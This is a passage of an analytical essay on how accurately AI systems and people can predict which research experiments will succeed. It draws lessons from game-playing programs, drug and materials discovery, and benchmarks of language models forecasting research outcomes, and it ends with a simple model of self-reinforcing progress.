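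Exact rules matter almost as much. AlphaZero had a perfect copy of the rules, so it could simulate the consequences of any move and use what it found to correct the network. A research predictor can reason for longer about an experiment, but it has no rules from which to calculate the result. The lab has to run experiments to check its predictions, so improving the predictor uses the compute that better predictions are meant to save.

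Noisy experimental results are a smaller problem for the analogy between games and research. The result of a chess game is a noisy measure of whether a single mid-game move was good, yet AlphaZero learned from such results by averaging over millions of games. Averaging over many experiments also reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, such as those from poorly tuned baselines.

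A more serious problem is that each research insight changes the baseline that the next idea must improve, and knowledge about the old baseline may not carry over. In chess, the right move in a position never changes, so lessons from early training can stay useful. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same training method works for chess and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. If successive generations of AI research became harder at that rate, a lab with fixed compute would soon be unable to keep up, however well its loop worked.

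### Where research comes closest to a game

Improving a game-playing program is a form of research in which each trial takes very little compute. Stockfish's developers tested NNUE in 60,000 fast games, which measured its gain to within about two Elo points. Language models can now do some of this work. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests on a 13×13 Hex board, where search guided by heuristic rules won every game against search guided by a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In that comparison, the quality of the guidance mattered more than the search, although specialised Hex networks remained stronger than either program.

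Even in this favourable setting, researchers can't rely on tests that use little compute. Braun found that several plausible changes improved one part of the training process without improving the whole. He also considered tuning his chess program on small Go boards, where games are short, but judged that the results were unlikely to transfer. AI labs face the same difficulty when they test ideas on small models.

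Speeding up code is probably the task most like a game. A lab can check that a faster version gives the same output, measure its running time, and keep the same target for months. A loop like AlphaZero's could work well there. But faster code mainly lets a lab run more experiments and does little to help it choose them.

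## Drug and materials discovery

Chemists have used computers to rank untested molecules for about thirty years, so drug discovery has a long record of what happens when predictions replace some experiments. Programs have become much better at picking molecules that pass the first laboratory test, but this has not obviously made approved drugs cheaper to find. Materials researchers have measured their savings more carefully, though mostly in the early stages of discovery.

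### Finding a first active molecule

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. To find a starting point, companies often use robots to test a large library of molecules against the target, a method called high-throughput screening. A molecule that shows activity is called a hit. Chemists modify the hit to make it stronger and safer, and researchers test the best versions in cells and animals. Those that do well enter human trials, where phase I mainly tests safety and phases II and III test whether the drug works. About 10% of the programmes that reach human trials end in approval, according to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024).

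In virtual screening, a program scores the molecules first, and the laboratory tests only those with the best scores. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (Wallach, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) describes 318 projects that used AtomNet, a neural network from the company Atomwise. AtomNet predicts whether a molecule will bind to a protein, using a three-dimensional model of the molecule attached to the protein.

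Academic laboratories chose the targets for 296 of these projects. For each target, the program ranked millions of commercially available molecules and left out any that resembled known binders. It then grouped similar molecules and picked the top scorer from each group. The laboratories tested about 85 molecules per target.

The AtomNet screens found at least one hit for 215 targets (73%), and on average 5.5% of the tested molecules were hits. The paper also gives a rate of 7.6%, which excludes projects with no hits. High-throughput screening typically has a hit rate of 0.001% to 0.151%, so AtomNet's rate was at least 36 times as high. Even at 0.151%, testing 85 random molecules per target would find a hit for only about 12% of targets.

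The comparison is loose, because the high-throughput rates come from other libraries and other targets. Some of the hits were also false. Laboratories retested hits from 49 projects at several doses and confirmed about half. The false hits probably don't reverse the result, since up to 95% of high-throughput screening hits can also be false.

For 70% of the academic targets, AtomNet's training data contained no molecules active against the target or any close relative of it. Its hit rate on those targets was 5.3%, compared with 6.1% on the rest. A predictor can therefore work on unfamiliar problems, at least when the same physics governs all of them. New training methods for AI models may not have anything as dependable in common.

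These hits have rarely led to drugs so far. Wallach and colleagues cite an analysis of 156 molecules that had reached human trials. Only 1% came from virtual screening, while over 90% came from high-throughput screening or from reworking molecules in other companies' patents. That 1% is one or two molecules, too few to show whether drugs found by virtual screening do better in trials. There is also no strong reason to expect them to, because AtomNet predicts whether a molecule acts on a target, not whether acting on that target helps patients.

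### The long fall in drugs per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. The cost per drug rose nearly a hundredfold over that period. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

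Early research became far more productive over the same decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote estimates that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year by the end of the 1990s. They also quote estimates that the cost of testing a library against a target fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. If screening kept a constant share of research budgets, companies ran about 30 times as many tests per approved drug by the late 2000s as in the mid-1990s.

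Costs might have risen even faster without these tools. New drugs also have to compete with a growing stock of effective older ones, which makes each new discovery worth less. Still, the record shows that output can fall even as early testing increases hugely. Most of that increase came from running more tests rather than choosing them better, so the warning applies more to labs that rely on running many experiments than to those that rely on choosing them well.

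### Why accuracy can outweigh quantity

Scannell and Bosley explain the contrast with a model in which each candidate drug has a score on an early test, X, and a true value in patients, V. As in the best-of-n model, X and V follow bell curves with a correlation of r, which Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity.

The company accepts candidates whose score is at least x, and a candidate is good if its true value is at least v. The chance that an accepted candidate is good is then

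P(X ≥ x and V ≥ v) / P(X ≥ x).

This chance depends only on r, on the share of candidates that are good, and on the share that the company accepts. A company that accepts only the best one in 10,000 candidates has to screen 10,000 for each one it accepts, so a stricter test requires more screening. The table applies the model to a pool in which 1% of candidates are good.

| Candidates screened per candidate accepted | Chance of being good at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.4 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.6 |
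|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 21% | 34% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 35% | 57% | 79% |

A company that screens 10,000 candidates with an accuracy (r) of 0.5 does about as well as one that screens a million with an r of 0.4. With an r of 0.1, even screening 10,000 times as many candidates hardly helps.

Screening more candidates sometimes helps more than raising r. For a company that screens 100 candidates with an r of 0.4, the chance of success rises from 9% to 14% if it screens ten times as many, but only to 13% if r rises to 0.5. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, though, a change of 0.1 in r matters more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. They suspect that most drug researchers would dismiss such a small difference in r as experimental noise.

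In practice, companies use several tests in a row. Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is good by the ratio of its pass rate for good candidates to its pass rate for bad ones. If about one candidate in 1,000 is good, three tests that each pass good candidates ten times as often as bad ones raise the odds to about even.

That calculation works only if each test keeps its tenfold advantage among the candidates that passed the earlier ones, and tests that duplicate each other lose that advantage. Scannell and Bosley give an example in which a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that correlates at 0.9 with patient results needs 14 candidates per success. Two tests that correlate at 0.7 with patient results and with each other need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. The single accurate test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates.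 An extra test can make the accepted group worse if it mostly duplicates an earlier one and correlates poorly with patient results.

They suggest that drug research has used up its best tests. A laboratory test that predicts patient results well soon leads to effective treatments, and researchers move on to diseases that lack such a test. The average r of the tests still in use then falls, which can cancel large gains in speed and cost. They think this is more informative than saying that companies have picked the "low-hanging fruit", which often uses falling productivity to measure how hard the remaining drugs are to find.

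The idea is hard to check, because measuring r properly would mean giving patients many drugs that had failed the early test, which no company can do. Scannell and Bosley attribute a rise in approvals from about 2012 to more accurate tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. The rise fits their account, but they offered this explanation after it happened.

### Genetic evidence as a prior

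Human genetics can help predict results in patients more directly. If people with an unusual version of a gene get a disease more or less often than other people, the gene probably affects the disease, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein may affect it too. A company can use this information before it tests any molecules.

Minikel and colleagues matched genetic findings to 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it. The advantage was greatest in phases II and III, when companies test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase I.

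The effect is stronger when the evidence identifies the gene more clearly. For genes in a catalogue of inherited diseases, the factor was 3.7. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found a factor of 2.84 for variants that probably damage a protein, but 1.57 for indirect evidence from molecular measurements alone.

A prior can be this useful even when its overall correlation with success is low. If 10% of programmes succeed and 5% have genetic support, a factor of 2.6 implies success rates of about 24% with support and 9% without. A company that ran only supported programmes would need about four programmes per approval instead of ten. Yet the correlation between support and success across all programmes would be only about 0.11, because so few programmes have support.

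Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so companies didn't use it to choose them. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes that the benefit of choosing targets using genetic evidence remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019) provide some reassurance in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, finding that evidence from inherited diseases also predicted later successes.

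The factor of 2.6 also describes programmes that had already passed every earlier screen, so it doesn't mean that most genetic findings lead to drugs. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes behind inherited forms of the disease are targets of marketed drugs. Large population studies had linked another 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but only one of them is the target of a marketed drug that lacks support from inherited forms. Of 645 genes linked since then, two are such targets.

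Minikel and colleagues found no significant difference between old and new genetic discoveries in how well they predicted success. More genetic studies would therefore let companies use genetic evidence in more programmes, but wouldn't necessarily make that evidence more predictive. The saving per supported programme looks bounded, although the industry still makes little use of genetic evidence. Only 4.8% of programmes now in trials have genetic support, about the same share as among abandoned programmes.

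### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next. Researchers usually measure the benefit by the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a target divided by the number the program-guided method needs.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 acceleration factors from studies of batteries, catalysts, solar cells and other materials. They ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

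| Acceleration factor | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 3 |
| 2 to below 5 | 9 |
| 5 to below 10 | 8 |
| 10 to below 20 | 5 |
| 20 to below 50 | 5 |
| 50 or more | 3 |

The baseline was usually random choice. After 69 random experiments, a laboratory has about a 50% chance of having found one of the best 1% of options. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need about 12 experiments for the same chance.

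Only two of the 33 results compare a method with human choices, and both factors are 1.3. One of those methods was random search. The other comparison involved only one setting, temperature, which is easy for people to tune by hand.

People do worse when there are more settings. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten settings. The chemists' prior knowledge gave them 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but the optimiser made better use of the results and had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

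Programs can also use prior knowledge. In a study of structures designed to absorb energy, a program that started with results from computer simulations needed a tenth as many physical experiments as the same program without them. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much prior knowledge improves a good search method.

As with the tuning programs for machine learning, the factor depends heavily on the target. Experiments on the same kind of structure gave a factor of 18 when the target was the best grid-search result, and 56 when it was the best guided-search result. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation in which 100 guided experiments matched 10,000 random ones. After 25 experiments, the guided search had scored only twice as high as random search.

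Most of the evidence is also indirect, because in 19 of the 33 cases researchers replayed a search on data they already had. The median factor in those cases was 5, compared with 18 in the seven cases where researchers ran both searches as new physical experiments. Seven results are too few to show that physical experiments benefit more, especially as researchers may be more likely to publish impressive results.

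Acceleration factors tended to be larger when there were more settings to choose. But within a campaign, the improvement over random search peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then shrank, because random search kept finding better options while the guided search had few left to find.

### Rising hit rates in GNoME

Most of these laboratories begin each new problem with little knowledge from previous ones. Google DeepMind's GNoME project instead improved one predictor over several rounds and used it to search for stable crystals, meaning those that would not release energy by separating into other known substances (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*).

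In each round, a program generated candidate crystals, mostly by altering known ones. A neural network estimated their energies and discarded those that seemed unstable. The researchers then calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory, a standard method from quantum physics that uses much more compute. They added the results to the network's training data before the next round.

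Over six rounds, the share of calculated crystals that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80%, so the number of calculations per stable crystal fell at least 13-fold. For a version of the network that was given only a chemical formula, the share rose from under 3% to 33%, so the number fell at least 11-fold.

GNoME's selection improved by learning from the tests it chose, but this kind of improvement can soon approach its limit. The main version reduced the number of calculations needed per hit by an average factor of about 1.5 per round. At a hit rate of 80%, perfect prediction could save only a further factor of 1.25.

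The hit rate also depends on a fixed baseline. Merchant and colleagues counted a crystal as a hit if it was stable compared with substances in an existing database, the Materials Project. They found 2.2 million such structures, but only 381,000 (17%) remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. An AI lab would face the same problem if it found many training methods that each beat the old baseline but didn't improve on one another.

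DeepMind's researchers describe the result as a roughly tenfold increase in known stable materials. This claim is about calculated stability and has some support. When they repeated the calculations with a more accurate method, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements still appeared stable. Other scientists had also independently made 736 of the predicted structures. But those scientists didn't pick crystals at random from GNoME's list, so we can't tell from the matches what share of the list anyone could make, or how many of the materials would be useful.

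### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested whether predicted crystals could be made. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target materials that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed, heated and X-rayed the powders. If the first recipes failed, another program used the results to propose new ones.

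In 17 days the laboratory made 36 of the 57 targets (63%). It tried 353 recipes, about ten for each compound it made, and 30% of them worked. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on the literature. The learning program improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. Nobody compared the laboratory with human chemists or random recipes, so the study doesn't provide an acceleration factor.

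The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed the synthesis of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Some scientists called for its retraction, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge concerns about whether X-ray patterns could identify the compounds unambiguously and whether the compounds were new.

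The corrected paper treats four of the original successes as inconclusive. It describes the targets only as "new to the lab", meaning they were absent from the data used to train the recipe models. Many of the successful samples also contained large amounts of other substances. The A-Lab therefore showed that a robotic system can often make compounds for which it has no recipe, but not that it had discovered dozens of new materials.

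Among the 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a compound's calculated stability and whether the laboratory could make it. All the targets had already passed a strict stability test, so the differences between them were small. A score that helps reject bad candidates may not help choose among those that pass.

There is little evidence on whether such tools increase the output of a whole research organisation. A 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported large gains at a materials company, but MIT, where he was a student, has disowned the study, so it should not count as evidence.

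### How much of an early saving reaches the end

The benefit of a predictor depends on which stage's results it predicts. In a simple example, each drug programme costs 1 unit before human trials and 9 during them, and one in ten succeeds, so an approved drug costs 100 units. A virtual screen that made all the early work free would reduce this to 90, a factor of 1.1. Evidence that multiplied the success rate by 2.6 would reduce it to about 38. The second saving would be smaller in practice, because companies stop many failing programmes before spending their full budgets, but it would probably still be much larger than the first.

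The virtual screen has the same limit that confirmation runs impose. Genetic evidence avoids much of that limit because it predicts which candidates will fail the final tests. An AI lab should likewise prefer a predictor trained on which ideas improve large models to one trained on which ideas pass small tests.

AI labs can train and check such a predictor much faster than drug companies can. Drug programmes that began with genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the genetic discovery to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval. Large training runs take weeks or months. An AI lab can also test ideas that its predictor rejected without putting anyone at risk, so it can measure r directly.

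Distinguishing an r of 0.5 from 0.4 with reasonable confidence requires testing about 500 ideas. If each test used about 300 chip-hours, as Hugging Face's standard ablation does, the total would be 150,000 chip-hours, or roughly half the compute of SmolLM3's final run. A leading company could easily run that many tests, but not at the size of its largest models. It would still have to assume that results from medium-sized models hold for the largest ones, much as drug researchers assume that results in animals hold for people.

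The process that Scannell and Bosley suspect in drug research could also occur in AI. Labs probably first adopt the ideas that show clear benefits in small tests. More of the remaining ideas would then be ones that work only in large models, so small tests would become a less accurate guide to them. A lab could redesign its small tests after each new model's large run, but each redesign would have only one new large result to draw on.

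## Can AI systems tell which research ideas will work?

The amount of compute an AI lab could save by choosing experiments better depends on its predictor's accuracy, r. Researchers have begun to measure this accuracy for language models. Some studies compare a model's predictions with the results of experiments. Others compare its choices with experts' preferences or citation counts, which are easier to collect but may not identify the ideas that work.

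### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of 1,585 pairs of methods from conference papers. The two methods in each pair share a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and one paper had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The predictor reads descriptions of both methods without their results, then predicts which one won on more benchmarks. It is given each pair in both orders, and its answer counts as correct only if it is right both times.

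GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 51.9% with no special training. A version that had trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and could look up earlier papers scored 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the skill seems to need a capable model as well as examples. Wen, Si and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing. That may be too harsh, since a model that guessed afresh each time would pick the right idea in both orders of a pair only a quarter of the time.

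They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs could be due to chance, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The experts agreed with one another barely more than if they had guessed at random. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, and random guessing would produce 69%.

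Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the system couldn't have memorised the result. The descriptions may still contain hints, because they come from papers written after the results were known. Wen, Si and colleagues checked 289 features, such as mathematical complexity, that might give away the winner. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winner had more of the feature, and 68.5% when it didn't. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from surface features, although a feature like complexity can also be a real reason an idea succeeds.

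Unpublished ideas provide a cleaner test. Researchers spent about 100 hours implementing each of 33 new ideas. The system then compared each idea with its baseline and was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline would also beat random guessing if most of the new ideas failed.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Its trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training and test ideas in this comparison came from the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were doing best at the time. The paper reports that the skill also transferred to newer ideas from other fields.

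Their test also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this rule excludes 43% of all pairs. A predictor with an r of 0.55 would order about 69% of all pairs correctly, but about 77% of the pairs that pass the rule. Across all pairs, an accuracy of A corresponds to an r of sin(π(A − ½)), so treating 77% as the accuracy on all pairs would give an r of 0.75 instead of 0.55. Excluding close pairs can therefore make a predictor look much better than it is, although a lab also loses less by picking the worse idea from a close pair.

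### From pairwise accuracy to experiments saved

Suppose a fifth of a lab's ideas are good, and its predictor scores a good idea above a bad one 77% of the time. Suppose also that the scores of good ideas and bad ideas each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a good idea's score and a bad one's then has a standard deviation of √2, so the good idea scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two average scores. Setting this probability to 77% gives a d of 1.04.

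If the lab has 1,000 ideas and tests the 100 with the highest scores, it tests 57 of the 200 good ideas (29%) and 43 of the 800 bad ones (5%). The hit rate rises from 20% to 57%, and the number of tests per insight falls by a factor of 2.9, from 5 to about 1.75. But the lab leaves 143 good ideas untested, and it has to come up with 17.5 ideas per insight instead of 5.

| Pairwise accuracy | Hit rate in the top 10% | Saving | Hit rate in the top 1% | Saving |
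|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 1.6 | 39% | 1.9 |
| 64% | 37% | 1.8 | 48% | 2.4 |
| 77% | 57% | 2.9 | 79% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 83% | 4.1 | 98% | 4.9 |

No predictor could save more than a factor of 5 here. If only 5% of ideas were good, a predictor with a pairwise accuracy of 77% would save a factor of 3.7 in the top 10% and about 7.5 in the top 1%. These savings apply only to exploratory tests. If confirmation runs take 40% of the lab's research compute, cutting exploratory compute by a factor of 2.9 would cut the total by a factor of only 1.6.

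The bell-curve assumption matters because predictors with the same pairwise accuracy can have very different hit rates. A predictor that identifies 54% of the good ideas with certainty and ranks everything else at random orders 77% of good-bad pairs correctly. Every idea in its top 10% is good, so it saves the full factor of 5. A predictor that instead identifies 54% of the bad ideas and ranks the rest at random also has a pairwise accuracy of 77%, but only 35% of the ideas it doesn't rule out are good, so it saves a factor of 1.8. A lab would learn more by measuring the hit rate among its top-ranked ideas than by measuring pairwise accuracy.

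The calculation also assumes that a predictor tested on published methods would be as accurate on a lab's own untested ideas. Published pairs leave out most failures, and some of the recorded wins are false. If accuracy on a lab's ideas were closer to the 64% measured on unpublished ideas, testing only the top 10% would cut compute by a factor of about 1.8.

### Forecasting new experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments, so no model could have seen the results. Three language models proposed and implemented changes to programs for eight past contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Five models read the current program, its score and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. The study included 269 ideas after excluding failures.

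Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 between its predictions and the actual changes in score. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached 0.64 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.62, while the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 reached 0.42 and 0.36. Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. All five models underestimated the size of large changes.

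These correlations are the most direct estimates of r for AI research so far. Many of the earlier examples used an r of 0.5. With an r of 0.70, ranking ten ideas in the best-of-n model would multiply the typical value of the tested idea by 2.9 instead of 2.2.

The design probably makes r look too high, however. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide spread of results, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. A lab would not choose from such a list. If an idea's purpose, to improve or worsen the score, accounted for 30% of the variation in results, and Opus 5.5 always recognised it, the correlation among ideas with the same purpose would be only about 0.52. The contests are also old and have public solutions, which the models may remember. But each idea had only one run, and random variation between runs makes r look too low.

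Accuracy also varied between contests. GPT-6 Astra's correlation was 0.90 on one and 0.14 on another, so a lab can't assume that a predictor that works well on one kind of problem will work well on others.

Testing a model on final scores instead of changes in score can make it look more skilful than it is. *MLE-World* (2026) is a model trained to predict the results of machine-learning programs. In its tests, statistics about each task were enough to predict many of the scores. The trained model did better than these statistics, but knowing only the typical score for a task doesn't help a lab choose between ideas for that task.

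Choosing test cases after seeing the predictions would be another source of error. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a benchmark on predicting training runs, avoided this by fixing 450 test runs before evaluating any model. This does not prevent leakage from results that were already public.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model as a predictor to choose which of a research agent's proposed solutions to run in full. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments. The further gain suggests that the pilots gave the predictor useful information it didn't get from reasoning alone. The scores don't measure how much compute the agent saved.

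### Comparing models and experts on compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured saved compute directly, using eight AI research tasks on problems such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. A model or a human expert designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The baseline for each task is the best of at least two human attempts, and 24 experts took part.

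On average, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's typical run against the best human run. A model can also gain by proposing better experiments, reading results more carefully or stopping bad runs early, so the result measures more than choosing between ideas.

As with tuning programs, the factor can be large even when the final scores are close. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with fast and reliable scoring, which many research problems lack. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the compute efficiency of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54. The experts could see the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

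The best experts were better at recognising noise. They measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that rarely repeats experiments would accept more false improvements when gains are small.

The tasks also provide little evidence about choosing between truly new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no components new to the literature in those or in the human submissions.

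### How ratings change after the work is done

Experts often judge ideas before anyone has tested them, so it matters whether their ratings predict how the finished projects turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each, and reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing who had written the ideas. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

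| Source of ideas | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Experts | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the experts' ideas on every measure. The experts' ideas ended up slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. A lab that relied on the first ratings would have favoured the model's ideas and gained nothing from it.

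Si and colleagues also report that an idea's ratings before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The later ratings are still opinions, and disagreement between reviewers lowers the correlation. But the people who gave them had seen the experimental results, so the weak correlation is a reason to doubt that expert approval is a good substitute for testing.

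### Agreement with experts

For some research, no quick experiment can settle which proposal is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark, published by Anthropic, that tests whether a model prefers the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The proposals include ways to find weaknesses in systems that monitor AI models.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four rating each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and rated them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

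To estimate human accuracy, they compared these labels with ratings from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who provided the label. The ratings matched the labels 77% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored narrowly above chance, and the other models' scores could be due to chance. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with another colleague and the models had not.

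Before discussion and without the confidence filter, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. If each researcher orders a pair correctly with probability a, and their errors are independent, two researchers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right only 62% of the time, while agreement of 77% implies 87%. A perfect judge would therefore match only about 87% of the benchmark's labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

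If researchers make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model could score well by copying those mistakes. The filters also make the labels more reliable by removing the pairs that researchers find hard, so the 77% doesn't measure how well experts choose among typical proposals.

Part of the models' poor performance came from misunderstanding the task. Models often preferred the proposal that answered the research question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same settings, Fable 5 got about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Removing the research question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so better instructions could probably close some of the gap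 with experts.

### Predicting citations

Citations provide far more data than expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, to pick the more cited paper. Their best model scored 82.7%, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, their best model scored 83.1%.

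A paper's citations depend on its topic, authors and timing as well as on whether its method works. Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution in one check and by topic in another, and training still produced a gain of 8 to 12 percentage points. These results make it less likely that the model merely recognises famous groups or popular subjects.

The model also predicted which papers would get more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy, although it was trained only on citations. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that its judgement generalises. It may also mean that the model learned what attracts attention, which would be of little use to a lab if the ideas it picks fail when tested. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure and that nobody ran experiments on the new ideas their system proposed.

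### Newer models and longer thinking

Newer models do better on some of these tests. In the tasks set by Jaffe and Sherburn, compute efficiency relative to experts rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5. It doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every 3 months after that. The quality of the final result doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so some of the faster growth in compute efficiency may reflect how the measure converts small differences in score into large differences in compute.

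On the safety proposals, by contrast, several recent models scored near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest on general tests. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which could hide a moderate trend. Another possibility is that models improve faster at research with a clear score than at research where people have to judge the result.

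Longer thinking helps some models. Bansal and colleagues found that between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.53 to 0.62 for GPT-6 Astra, but hardly changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. On the safety proposals, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more thinking, and it was the only model to improve in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

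Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and rules for stopping a run. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, and the total cost rose by 53%.

They tested prediction separately by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the same project. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and unavoidable noise accounted for at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and their error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. At that pace, better prediction can explain little of the recent rise in compute efficiency, which probably comes more from better proposals and more reliable tuning.

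## When better selection feeds on itself

Better models can improve a lab's research taste (the value it gains per experiment), and better taste can help the lab build the next model. This loop speeds up progress only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency, the capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of compute relative to a starting date. Let T be taste and X be experiment throughput, the number of experiments the lab runs per year. In a simple model,

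growth rate of S = k × T × X × S^(−β),

where k is a constant and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a lab that has doubled S needs twice as much research for each further 1% gain.

Suppose the lab's hardware and throughput are fixed, and taste grows as S^m. If m is 0.6, for example, doubling S multiplies taste by about 1.5. Replacing T with S^m gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β).

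Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows if m is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
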